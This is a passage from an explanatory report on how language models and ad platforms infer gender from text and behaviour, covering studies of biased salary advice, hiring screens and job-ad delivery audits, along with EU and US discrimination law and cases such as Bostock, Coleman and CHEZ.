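| Different topics | $1,677 | $1,681 |

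Changing the topic added between $173 and $194 to the difference, and changing the group added between $4 and $25. These figures average over many traits, so the effect of gender alone could be larger or smaller.

The newer models were also poor at guessing gender from a single conversation. Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, was right about 59% of the time, when always giving the most common answer would have been right 50% of the time. Khan and colleagues reported a much higher accuracy, 93.8%, for long Reddit histories. The conversations given to the newer models averaged only 3.4 turns, and many were about values or controversial issues. A chatbot that remembers months of conversations has much more text to draw on, so these results may understate the effect on regular users.

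A model can treat groups differently without guessing who belongs to them, because the topics people write about can vary with gender or age. Younger users, for example, talked more about looking for work, which partly explains why they got slightly lower salary recommendations.

Results also depend on how a study signals gender. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) compared names, explicit statements and conversation histories, and found that the gaps between groups varied with the cue. Very explicit cues produced more bias than subtler ones. Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. Results from one kind of cue are therefore a poor guide to results from another, and the salary gaps that Born and colleagues found with names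 may not apply to women who reveal their gender only through their writing.

The most direct evidence on style comes from Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*. They used GPT-4 to write two versions of each of 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters. One version used features that linguists have found more often in women's language: hedges such as "maybe", tag questions such as "isn't it?", words such as "we" and "our", and adjectives such as "lovely". The other was more direct and used "I" and "my". They then compared the replies of four models.

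The first version generally got plainer and less formal replies. The effect was clearest for emails and job applications, and weaker for the resignation letters, of which there were only 27. The difference in word count was significant only for GPT-4's emails, although the replies are described as shorter in the abstract. Copying the style of the request explained only part of the difference.

A plainer email isn't necessarily worse, and many people would prefer it. The rewriting also changed what the user asked for. "Let's compose an email together" invites collaboration, and the reply in the paper's example began with a line about being happy to help. Such openings could have made the replies look less formal if the scores included them. GPT-4 also put several features into each request, though real users rarely use some of them. Tag questions, for example, appeared in under 1% of the real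 material that Van Koevering and Field checked.

The models also probably weren't reacting to gender. When Van Koevering and Field asked for a woman's or a man's name at the end of the document, the reply barely changed. They suggest that models may use style as a stand-in for gender, partly because probes detected style and the gender of the name best in the same layer of a small Llama model. But they also conclude that the two were largely separate within that layer. This suggests that the model responded to style directly, in which case a man who writes "maybe we could" would get the same plain draft as a woman who does.

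Such an effect could still put women at a disadvantage if they write this way more often and the drafts serve them worse. But it would not come from a guess about gender, so deleting the guess wouldn't remove it. The experiments support each step from writing style to a guess about gender to worse advice under some conditions, but none demonstrates the whole sequence.

### Whether a true average is a defence

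A developer could reply that a model only reflects true averages. If more women than men want flexible hours, mentioning flexible hours to women first may seem helpful. The strength of this defence depends on whether the average is true, how much it reveals about a particular person, and how the advice affects people's choices.

Some stereotypes are probably true on average. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández drew most of their stereotyped items from 141 social science articles and included real preferences as well as common beliefs. Born and colleagues accept that women may, on average, value flexibility more than men do.

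The defence works less well for salaries. Women earn less than men on average, but a woman who asks what salary to aim for wants to know what someone with her qualifications can get, not what other women earn. If employers offer women less for the same job, a lower figure might predict her first offer more accurately, but a good adviser would tell her about the discrimination and help her respond to it. Silently lowering her target makes it easier for the employer to underpay her.

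A true average may also reveal little about an individual, especially after two uncertain steps. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of women and 40% of men care more about remote work than about a higher salary, and that a user's writing makes it 75% likely that she is a woman. If her writing has no other connection with her views on remote work, the probability that she puts remote work first is:

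0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%

With equal numbers of women and men, the figure for a user the model knows nothing about is 50%, so the guess has added five percentage points. A chatbot that treats her as certainly a woman will act as if the figure were 60%. Even when it is right about gender, it will be wrong about the priorities of four women in ten. Asking her instead takes one question and is much more reliable.

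Sometimes a group trait is relevant enough to justify different treatment. Yan and colleagues point out that age-appropriate film recommendations can protect a child, so removing every effect of age would do harm. Protecting children is a strong reason for caution, and an adult mistaken for a child loses little. Steering a woman away from share options has no similar justification, and a mistake could cost her a lot of money.

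The averages may also depend on the advice. Born and colleagues cite research in which the gap between women's and men's stated preferences for family-friendly terms narrowed when people saw what those terms would cost them in long-term pay. If a chatbot emphasises flexibility to women and pay to men, it may help create the difference its advice is supposed to reflect. An employer can compare the terms it offers to women and men, but candidates would have trouble noticing that the chatbot's advice differs because each sees only their own.

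### A possible feedback loop

If advice changes what people choose, stereotypes could reinforce themselves. For example, a model might guess that a user is a woman and recommend flexible hours. She then negotiates for them instead of a higher salary, and a later model learns from data in which women earn less and work flexibly. Researchers have tested some of these links much better than others.

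| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| From cues to an estimate of gender | Shown in templated conversations; weak in short real ones |
| From gender to different advice | Shown for statements, names and pronouns; small and inconsistent for real conversations |
| From advice to users' choices | Plausible, but not tested by Born and colleagues |
| From choices to a later model | Not tested by any of these studies |

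On the third link, Born and colleagues cite decades of research showing that people's expectations before a negotiation influence how they bargain and what they get. A lower target from a chatbot could plausibly have the same effect. But people may ignore the advice, compare it with published salaries or ask a friend, so a $5,820 gap in targets could have anything from a negligible to a substantial effect on actual pay. An experiment could test this by randomly giving candidates one of the two sets of advice and recording what they ask for.

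The last link also depends on developers, who choose the training data and can correct a model's answers afterwards. A pattern in society therefore need not be as strong in the next model.

Even a complete loop wouldn't necessarily make the gap grow without limit. Suppose that causes other than AI produce a gap of g between women's and men's choices. Each new model reproduces a fraction r of the gap in its training data, and a fraction k of the gap in its advice passes into what people choose. If r × k is less than 1, the gap settles at:

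g / (1 − r × k)

When g is 10 points and the model reproduces the whole gap (r = 1), the gap settles at about 11 points if a tenth of the gap in the model's advice reaches people's choices (k = 0.1), and at 20 if half does (k = 0.5). It keeps growing only if r × k reaches 1, which would require the model to exaggerate the gap in its data or people to follow its advice completely. The loop could also narrow the gap if a developer designed advice that draws women's attention to share options and men's to parental leave.

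A much shorter feedback loop can form without retraining. When ChatGPT stored a note that mentioned "his energy levels", later conversations could start from that wording whether or not the user had ever mentioned being a man. If the chatbot then recommends things men are supposed to like and the user asks more about them, those questions will look like further evidence that the guess was right.

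## Discrimination by proxy and by perceived gender

Discrimination law does not forbid stereotyping as such, and it applies only in certain areas, such as jobs, housing and the sale of goods and services. Courts developed most of it in cases where the employer or landlord knew the person's gender, so it is less clear how it applies to software that guesses gender or reacts to words women use more often. An employer that uses software to score covering letters and interviews the highest-scoring applicants could face most of these difficulties.

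### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. EU law allows employers to do this only under narrow exceptions, such as hiring a woman to play a female role, and a good motive does not excuse it. The closest US concept, disparate treatment, requires intent but not hostility. An employer who rejects women because he thinks they would be happier elsewhere still intends to treat them differently.

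Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. A minimum height for a job is a classic example, because it excludes more women than men. Under EU law, the employer must show that the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

The US counterpart is disparate impact. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, claimants must show that a particular practice disproportionately harms a group. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer does so, the claimants can still win by showing that it refused to adopt a less harmful alternative.

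### Software that computes a gender label

Suppose the employer runs a gender classifier on the letters and takes five points off every letter labelled "female". This is direct discrimination in the EU and disparate treatment in the US, even if the employer guessed the applicants' gender instead of asking. An accurate generalisation about women wouldn't justify the deduction either. In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled that an employer couldn't make women pay more into a pension scheme, even though women live longer on average.

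The law is less settled if the employer has a language model score the letters and the model estimates gender internally. If experimenters showed that changing the estimate changes the scores, applicants in the EU could argue that this is direct discrimination, since the employer's ignorance would not excuse it. A US employer who knew nothing about the estimate would probably lack the necessary intent, so applicants would have to rely on a disparate impact claim. An employer who learned of the estimate and kept using the model would have a weaker defense.

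### Software that uses words instead of a label

Many employers would try to avoid the problem by deleting the gender field. An example with invented numbers shows why this may not work. Suppose a company received applications from 500 women and 500 men, all equally qualified, and interviewed 30% of the women and 60% of the men. In their application letters, 80% of the women and 10% of the men mentioned netball, but among applicants of the same gender, mentioning it made no difference to the chance of an interview. The company now trains a model to predict from the letters alone who got an interview.

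| Letter | Women | Men | Interviewed in the past | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions netball | 400 | 50 | 150 of 450 | 33% |
| Doesn't mention netball | 100 | 450 | 300 of 550 | 55% |

The company then interviews every new applicant with a predicted chance above 50%, which means everyone who doesn't mention netball. If the new applicants are like the old ones, it interviews 20% of the women and 90% of the men. With the gender field, the model would have predicted 30% for every woman and 60% for every man, so the company would have interviewed all the men and no women. Deleting the field narrows the gap, but it is still much wider than it was before the company used a model. Deleting the field also means that the 50 men who mention netball don't get interviews.

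If an employer rejects applications that contain a word women use more often than men, both EU and US law would normally treat this as indirect discrimination, because the same rule applies to everyone. It becomes direct discrimination if the employer chose the word to exclude women. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court imagined an application form with a single box for anyone who is either Black or Catholic. An employer that rejected everyone who ticked the box would break the law, even if it never learned any applicant's race or religion.

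In Europe, using a proxy that is inseparable from gender can also be direct discrimination, whatever the intent. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Dekker* (1990) that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused a job for that reason. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a British council let people swim free once they reached state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. The House of Lords ruled that this directly discriminated against a 61-year-old man, although the council had only meant to help pensioners.

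Netball is much less closely tied to gender than pension age was. But a model can combine hundreds of weak cues into a score that separates women from men almost perfectly, and it is unclear whether a court should then look at the individual words or at the score.

### Evidence from hiring

Amazon's recruiting tool is the best-known example of discrimination through words. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, write that Amazon abandoned the tool after internal audits found gender bias. According to a 2018 Reuters report, Amazon had trained it on ten years of résumés, mostly from men. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers corrected it for those terms but couldn't be sure it wouldn't discriminate through others, and Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

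Correcting a program's predictions for gender can still leave some women worse off than others. In *Social Norm Bias* (2021), Cheng, De-Arteaga and colleagues trained programs to predict people's occupations from 397,340 online biographies, without names or pronouns. Recruiters can use such predictions to find candidates. In many occupations, the programs identified the occupation more reliably for one gender than for the other. A common correction, setting separate thresholds for women and men, reduced this gap to zero.

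The researchers then compared women with other women, using a second program to score how closely each biography resembled women's biographies in general, after balancing the data so that occupation alone wouldn't give gender away. The first program tended to give women higher scores for mostly male occupations if their biographies read more like men's, and for mostly female occupations if they read more like other women's. For one type of model, the correlation between an occupation's share of women and the advantage of having a biography more like other women's was 0.85, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

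The correction left that figure unchanged. Lowering the threshold for women selects more of them but doesn't change how they rank against each other, so in a male-dominated occupation the women whose text reads most like men's still rank highest among women. A US employer probably couldn't use this correction on job applicants, because Title VII forbids different cutoff scores for women and men on employment tests.

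Some of the preference may be reasonable: the word "computer" was slightly more typical of men's biographies, but it is also relevant to whether someone is a software engineer. When Cheng and colleagues scored the biographies using only words irrelevant to the occupation, the correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.60. For BERT, the most advanced model they tested, it fell from 0.46 to about zero, so the bias they describe may depend heavily on the model.

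More recent studies have tested LLMs as recruiters. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote 100 nameless résumés for real jobs in Singapore. They made 40 versions of each, differing only in the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies listed. Building custom PCs, for example, suggested a man, and baking pastries a woman. The LLMs they asked to guess the candidate's gender were nearly always right, although the researchers had picked the details to be recognisable.

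When 18 LLMs scored each résumé separately, the male versions ranked higher than the female ones in all four ethnic groups, by about one place out of eight. When the models instead compared each version with a résumé that had no details suggesting gender or ethnicity, men did better among Chinese and Caucasian candidates, and women did better among Indian and Malay ones. Tan and colleagues found similar rankings in female-dominated and male-dominated jobs, which suggests that the models were not just treating a robotics club as a sign of technical skill, as a recruiter reasonably might.

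Style can matter as well as content. Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, gave seven LLMs pairs of interview answers with the same content, with one answer in each pair hedged with phrases such as "I think" and "perhaps". The hedged answers averaged 2.61 on a five-point scale and the confident ones 3.28.

That is a large penalty for hedging, but it may lower women's scores only slightly more than men's. In research that Kharchenko and colleagues cite, women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words in job interviews and men used 20.3. If the hedged answers contained 40 hedges per 1,000 words and the penalty rises in proportion to the number of hedges, women would score only about 0.03 points lower than men on average. A woman who hedges a lot would lose much more, but so would a man who does, which makes it hard for her to show that the practice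 disadvantages women.

Applicants may not have chosen the gendered wording themselves. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examines German résumés that several LLMs wrote for women and men with identical qualifications. Gender could still be recovered from the text after the names had been removed and the language made gender-neutral. Gendered wording can also come from the people who assess applicants. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) cites research in which assessors writing feedback for medical students were more likely to use words about family and children when the student was a woman.

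Some LLMs favour men and others favour women. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), all five models favoured women when names on Japanese résumés indicated gender. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi asked smaller models to choose between an equally qualified "Mr. X" and "Ms. X" for each of 332,044 Indian job postings. One model chose the woman 1.4% of the time and another 87.3%. The law protects men from discrimination too, and bias varies between models, so an employer can't rely on a test of a different model or assume that any bias will favour men.

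### Acting on a wrong guess

Suppose the classifier labels a man's letter "female" and the employer rejects him for it. This could happen often if most applicants are men. With 900 male and 100 female applicants, as on the forum in the earlier example, and a classifier that is right about 90% of each group, an employer who rejects everyone labeled "female" would reject 90 men and 90 women.

The man would probably have a claim in the EU. Sharon Coleman, a legal secretary in London, said her employer had treated her worse than other parents because her son was disabled. In *Coleman v Attridge Law* (2008), the Court of Justice held that such treatment could be direct disability discrimination even though she wasn't disabled herself. It reasoned that the law forbids treatment on certain grounds, whether or not the victim belongs to a particular category of people. An employer who rejects a man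 because it thinks he is a woman is likewise acting on the ground of sex. But Coleman's case concerned her association with someone who really was disabled, and the court did not rule on mistakes about a claimant's own sex.

US law is less certain. Title VII forbids discrimination because of "such individual's" sex, and an employer could argue that this means only the person's actual sex. Lower courts have disagreed about whether Title VII covers discrimination based on a mistaken belief about someone's race or national origin.

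Two Supreme Court decisions give the man limited help. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), an accounting firm had declined to make Ann Hopkins a partner, and one partner had advised her to walk, talk and dress more femininely. The court accepted that penalising a woman for not fitting a stereotype of women can be sex discrimination. This reasoning would help a woman whose letter the software marked down as too blunt for a woman. It helps the mislabelled man less, because the classifier penalises feminine writing in women as well as men.

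In *Bostock*, the court held that firing someone for being gay or transgender is sex discrimination. It asked whether the employer would have acted differently if the employee's sex had been different. Under this test, an employer discriminates by sex if it fires a man for being attracted to men but would have kept a woman who was attracted to men.

If we change an applicant's sex but keep the letter the same, a text classifier gives the same label and the employer makes the same decision. By that reasoning, even a woman penalised after being correctly labelled female would have no claim, which can't be right when the employer's rule is to mark women down. It makes more sense to change the label and see whether the decision changes. That comparison also works for a man mislabelled as a woman, and for non-binary applicants, whose label is always wrong. If mislabelled applicants had no claim,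 an employer could protect itself from some claims by using a less accurate classifier.

### Interest groups made up mostly of women

A recruitment agency could also sort applicants by what they write about, without guessing anyone's gender. It might put some of them in a group called "community and care" that is 80% women, and send that group only part-time vacancies.

The nearest EU case is *CHEZ* (2015). A Bulgarian electricity company put the meters in a mostly Roma district six or seven metres up on posts, saying that people there tampered with them. Elsewhere it put them below two metres. Anelia Nikolova, a shopkeeper in the district who was not Roma, complained that she couldn't read hers. The Court of Justice held that she could claim discrimination because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours. The practice would be direct discrimination if the company had adopted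 it for reasons connected with the ethnic origin of most residents. If not, it could still be indirect discrimination.

By the same reasoning, the agency would be discriminating directly if it sent the group part-time jobs because it assumed the members were women. Otherwise, it might be discriminating indirectly. The men in the group might have a claim too. *CHEZ* was about ethnic origin, so courts might not apply all of it to sex. In the US, the agency's practice would fall under disparate impact unless it had chosen the group as a stand-in for women. The men would probably find it harder to bring a claim there, because disparate-impact claims are about harm to a protected group.

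In *Affinity Profiling and Discrimination by Association in Online Behavioural Advertising*, Wachter (2019) calls grouping people by their assumed interests "affinity profiling". She argues that treating people significantly worse because of an assumed affinity with a group should count as discrimination by association, even though a company might argue that having an affinity with a group is different from belonging to it. People could then bring a claim without being members of the group, and members wouldn't have to reveal that they belong to it. This matters most for traits such as sexual orientation. Advertisers might infer that from someone's friends, perhaps wrongly, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Public at risk of discrimination from online behavioural advertising*.

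Wachter's proposal would protect people whom the software misclassified as women, but it stretches the idea of association. Coleman had a disabled son and Nikolova had Roma neighbours, while someone who writes about community work may have no particular connection to women. A court would still need to decide which interests are close enough to gender, and the obvious starting point is the share of women among people who share an interest, which leads back to indirect discrimination. Wachter also acknowledges that companies' secrecy about their methods makes discrimination hard to prove.

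### Whether every useful feature is a proxy

Almost everything an employer might want to know about an applicant correlates with some protected attribute. Engineering degrees are more common among men, and years of experience increase with age. If the law banned every proxy, employers could do little but hire at random.

One reply is to check whether a feature is still informative among women and among men separately. Cheng and colleagues counted a word as relevant to an occupation only if both women and men in that occupation used it more than other people of their gender did. In the invented example, netball fails a similar test because the company interviewed 30% of the women and 60% of the men whether or not they mentioned it. The word helped the model only as a clue to gender. An engineering degree would pass if it predicted good work among both women and men.

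The test can miss subtler bias in past decisions. If managers used to prefer women who wrote like men, a masculine style would also predict which women got interviews, so it could pass the test. The employer would do better to predict how well people do the job, although managers' ratings of their work may contain the same bias.

The legal test is whether an employer can justify its screening tool. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, says in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that this depends on whether the tool measures what the job requires. An employer hiring engineers can therefore require an engineering degree even if this excludes more women than men, but it would have much more trouble justifying penalizing applicants for mentioning netball. Claimants can also propose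 an alternative, such as a short work sample in place of a covering letter.

### Disparate impact in the US today

The federal government has largely stopped using the theory of disparate impact. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) describes how a 2025 executive order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop it. In June 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional because they pressured employers into racial discrimination. The Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC's proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on hiring practices went to the White House for review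 in October.

The opinion would also make it easier for employers to defend their screening tools. The Justice Department says an employer only has to show that a practice is "reasonable, useful, or helps serve a valid business purpose". The company in the netball example might argue that its model is useful because it saves managers from reading a thousand letters.

However, disparate impact is still in the text of Title VII. The opinion binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that it doesn't end private lawsuits or claims under state law. The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue that the opinion is wrong, that it ignores decades of Supreme Court decisions, and that it offers no evidence that the doctrine forces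 employers to discriminate (abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact*, 2026).

The opinion's argument may be weaker for gender. It focuses on race (Religion Clause, *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional*, 2026), and the US Constitution restricts the government's use of sex less strictly than its use of race. But the same provision of Title VII covers both, so a court that narrowed it for race might well narrow it for sex.

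The Supreme Court may soon change how people prove that someone deliberately used a proxy. In October 2026, it agreed to hear a case in which parents say a Maryland school district designed a neutral admissions policy for selective middle schools to disadvantage Asian American students (Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*). Lower courts dismissed the case because those students were still not underrepresented compared with the pool of applicants. The Supreme Court will consider whether the parents must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination. If it rules that they needn't, applicants may find it easier to challenge an employer that chose a neutral criterion because of its link to gender, even if women still did relatively well. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* notes that the decision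 could also affect disparate impact in employment. Until then, applicants whom a screening program rejects can still sue for disparate impact, but they can expect little help from federal agencies in finding out how the program works.

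## Inferred gender in advertising

Many people apply for a job because they saw it advertised, so advertising systems influence who applies before a screening program can reject anyone. These systems can show a vacancy mainly to men even if the employer wants everyone to see it and nobody has inferred any user's gender.

### From behaviour to advertisement

A platform collects data on what its users do. It may use the data to label accounts "female" or "male", as X and Google do, or to predict what each user will click on, which doesn't require a label.

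The advertiser then chooses an audience. According to *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019), Facebook let advertisers select users by age, gender, location or interests, upload a list of particular people, or ask for users who resembled the people on a list.

Finally, the platform decides who in that audience sees the advertisement. Whenever a user opens a page with space for one, the platform runs an automatic auction among the advertisers who want to reach that user. The highest bid doesn't always win. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula used by Meta, which owns Facebook:

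total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. Advertisers generally set a budget and let Meta bid for them, so they see neither the bids nor the predictions.

A gender skew can arise at any of these steps. If X labels a woman "male", she drops out of every audience of women. X has little commercial reason to correct all such mistakes, because advertising can tolerate many wrong labels, as Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues point out.

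Advertisers can skew who sees an advertisement by selecting only men, but they can also do so without mentioning gender. If a company uploads a list of its mostly male engineers and asks to reach similar people, its advertisement may reach mostly men. In 2019, Facebook agreed to stop advertisers from selecting people by age or gender for housing, job and credit advertisements. A later audit, which Imana and colleagues summarise, still found demographic bias in Facebook's tools for finding similar people.

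The auction can skew who sees an advertisement even if the target audience is balanced. Suppose, with invented figures and ignoring quality scores, that an employer bids $1 per click for a job advertisement. The platform predicts that 2% of women and 1.5% of men would click, so the advertisement is worth 2 cents in an auction to reach a woman and 1.5 cents in one to reach a man. A shop's advertisement is worth 3 cents for women and 1 cent for men. The employer therefore wins the auctions for men and loses those for women, although women are more likely to click on its advertisement. If it doubled its bid, it would win both.

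### Audits from 2014 to 2021

The best-known experiments are now old, and the platforms have changed since. They are still useful for separating the causes of skewed delivery.

For *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2015), Datta, Tschantz and Datta created 1,000 simulated users in 2014 and set the gender of half to female and half to male in Google's advertising settings. All of them visited 100 employment websites and then a news site, where the researchers recorded the advertisements. Two of the advertisements were for a coaching service that promised executive jobs paying over $200,000. Google showed these two 1,852 times to the male users and 318 times to the female users.

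This was the only one of five gender experiments to find a statistically significant difference. When the researchers repeated it two months later, the coaching advertisements appeared just 48 times, always to male users. The researchers could not tell whether Google or the advertiser was responsible.

In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) advertised information about science and technology careers on Facebook to both women and men in 191 countries. Over 20% more men than women saw the advertisement. Women who saw it were more likely than men to click on it, so a lack of interest couldn't explain the gap. The gap was also unrelated to women's education or employment in each country.

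Lambrecht and Tucker concluded that women were more expensive to reach because other advertisers also wanted their attention. They cited research showing that women control much household spending, and data from an online retailer whose female visitors were more likely to buy after clicking. This explanation fits the evidence well, but the study didn't vary the price at random to test it.

Ali and colleagues varied the budget while keeping the advertisement and the target audience the same. With very low budgets, over 55% of the people who saw the advertisement were men, and with high budgets, under 45% were. We would expect this if women cost more to reach.

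The content of an advertisement mattered even more. Ali and colleagues sent advertisements for bodybuilding and cosmetics to the same kind of audience with the same budget. Men made up over 75% of those who saw the bodybuilding advertisements, and women made up over 90% of those who saw the cosmetics advertisements. Most of the difference came from the pictures.

To find out whether users' reactions caused this, the researchers made pictures almost completely transparent. Users saw a white square, but software could still read the image. When the audience was all US users, 58% of those who saw the hidden "masculine" pictures were men, compared with 44% for the "feminine" ones. Users couldn't have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software was probably classifying the images and predicting who would be interested.

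Ali and colleagues then advertised real vacancies, again targeting identical audiences. The advertisements for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90% male, and those for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was 85% female. The audiences reached by their housing advertisements varied little by gender but did vary by race.

A platform could argue that these differences reflect people's qualifications. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) tested this by comparing similar jobs at companies with different workforces. For example, 98% of delivery drivers at the pizza chain Domino's were men, while over half of those at the grocery delivery service Instacart were women. The study also paired software jobs at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales jobs at a car dealer and a jeweller.

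In all nine comparisons, Facebook's delivery skewed by gender in the same direction as the existing workforces, and the Domino's vacancy reached a higher proportion of men than the Instacart one. The researchers had asked Facebook to maximise responses to these advertisements. When they asked it to reach as many people as possible instead, the gaps were smaller, but seven of the nine remained significant.

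On LinkedIn, only one of nine comparisons was significant, and it went against the existing pattern. But the samples were small. In one run, about 49% of the people known to have seen the Domino's advertisement were women, compared with 54% for Instacart. That gap could be due to chance or to a modest skew.

### A public agency's advertisements on Google

In the most recent audit, *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with a US state agency that used Google Search to advertise help for small businesses and wanted to reach women and men equally. Over 31 weeks in 2024, the agency ran two campaigns, telling Google to maximise clicks in one and further activity on the agency's website in the other.

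In the first campaign, 55% of the views by users with a gender label went to users labelled male. The second had no consistent skew. Users labelled male clicked more often in the first campaign, which may be why Google favoured them, but the researchers could not observe how the auction worked.

They then tried splitting the budget equally between women and men. This reduced the male share only to 52%, because ad views by women cost more. It also excluded everyone whose gender Google lists as "unknown". Earlier research suggests that these users are more likely to be poor or non-binary.

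Google doesn't let advertisers target the unknown group separately, so Corpus and Koenecke combined it with women in some campaigns and with men in others. This was cheaper than targeting women or men alone, and it brought spending on women and men closer together. But 54.7% of the labelled views still went to users labelled male, and the margin of error was more than one percentage point, so there is little evidence that it made delivery more equal.

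None of these audits tested gender inferred from people's writing:

| Audit | Service | Source of gender |
|---|---|---|
| Datta and colleagues | Google advertisements on news sites | Declared in the settings of simulated users |
| Lambrecht and Tucker | Facebook | Facebook's figures for advertisers |
| Ali and colleagues | Facebook | Facebook's figures for advertisers |
| Imana and colleagues (2021) | Facebook and LinkedIn | Voter records, matched through users' locations |
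| Corpus and Koenecke | Google Search | Google's labels, from settings or browsing |

What people wrote may still have affected who saw the advertisements. The agency's advertisements appeared only when people typed certain business terms into Google, and Facebook could have used people's posts to predict who would click. But the results don't show how much guessing someone's gender from their writing changes the advertisements they see.

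### Meta's correction system

In 2022, Meta settled a case in which the US Justice Department accused it of discriminatory housing advertising. Meta agreed to build the Variance Reduction System, which compares the people who see an advertisement with the people who could have seen it.

The comparison starts with everyone in the advertiser's chosen audience who has recently seen any advertisement on Meta's platforms. If women account for half of all the advertisements this audience saw in the past 30 days, the target for women is 50%. The gap between the target and the actual delivery is called the variance:

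variance = ½ × (gap for men + gap for women)

If 40% of an advertisement's views go to men and 60% to women, each gap is 10 percentage points, so the variance is 10%. The settlement required Meta to keep the gender variance at or below 10% for 91.7% of housing advertisements with at least 1,000 views.

When an advertisement drifts from its target, the system raises or lowers Meta's bids for particular users, using a numerical summary of each user instead of their gender. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if the system works, the outcome is much the same as if it had used gender directly. Meta measures the variance using the gender users have reported and leaves out views by people whose gender it doesn't know.

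Imana and colleagues tested the system in 2025 with 36 pairs of advertisements, switching it on for one advertisement in each pair. The system generally reduced the variance, but in 15 of the 18 gender tests the variance was below 5% even without it, so the strongest evidence that it works comes from the tests on race. Advertisements with the system reached about 10% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12% more.

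The settlement also left loopholes. It counts views rather than people, so showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal. It also gives small and large campaigns equal weight, so Meta could meet its targets while leaving many of the largest campaigns uncorrected. Imana and colleagues do not show that Meta used either loophole.

Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, where it seems to have less effect. Imana and colleagues ran an advertisement for a hair product and labelled it as housing, employment or credit. The housing label brought the racial variance below 10%, but the employment and credit labels did not. They did not run this test for gender, so it is unclear how well the system corrects the gender skew that earlier audits found in job advertisements. Court oversight of the settlement was due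 to end in June 2026, after which even the housing corrections could become voluntary.

### Rulings in the Netherlands and France

In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook discriminated by gender when it showed job advertisements to Dutch users. The women's rights foundation Clara Wichmann and the campaign group Global Witness had requested the ruling, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. The institute said that Facebook mainly showed "typically female professions" to women, and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm, as Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*.

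France's Defender of Rights, an independent watchdog, reached a similar conclusion in October 2025. Global Witness had also brought that case, with two French women's groups (Digital Watch, *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*). Meta rejected the decision the following month (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025).

Both bodies called the practice indirect discrimination. By this reasoning, a platform can discriminate by pursuing clicks, without intending to favour either gender. Neither ruling is legally binding, so the complainants may have to go to court to force Meta to change its system.

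### What EU law bars advertisers from using

Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, bans platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling that uses the GDPR's special categories of data, such as health or sexual orientation. Profiling means using software to evaluate or predict things about a person from their data.

Gender isn't one of those categories, so Article 26(3) doesn't stop a platform from showing advertisements for prams to all women aged 25 to 35. But the platform can't show them to a woman because it predicts she is pregnant, since pregnancy is information about her health. Article 28 gives children more protection by banning platforms from using profiling to choose advertisements for users they are reasonably certain are minors, whatever traits the profile contains.

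Even if Article 26(3) covered gender, it might not prevent a skew caused by prices in the auction. But the act does make such skews easier to find. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that very large platforms and search engines must publish a searchable record of their advertisements, with information about who received them. Meta's record includes targeting and delivery data for the EU.

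### Advertising drawn from chatbot conversations

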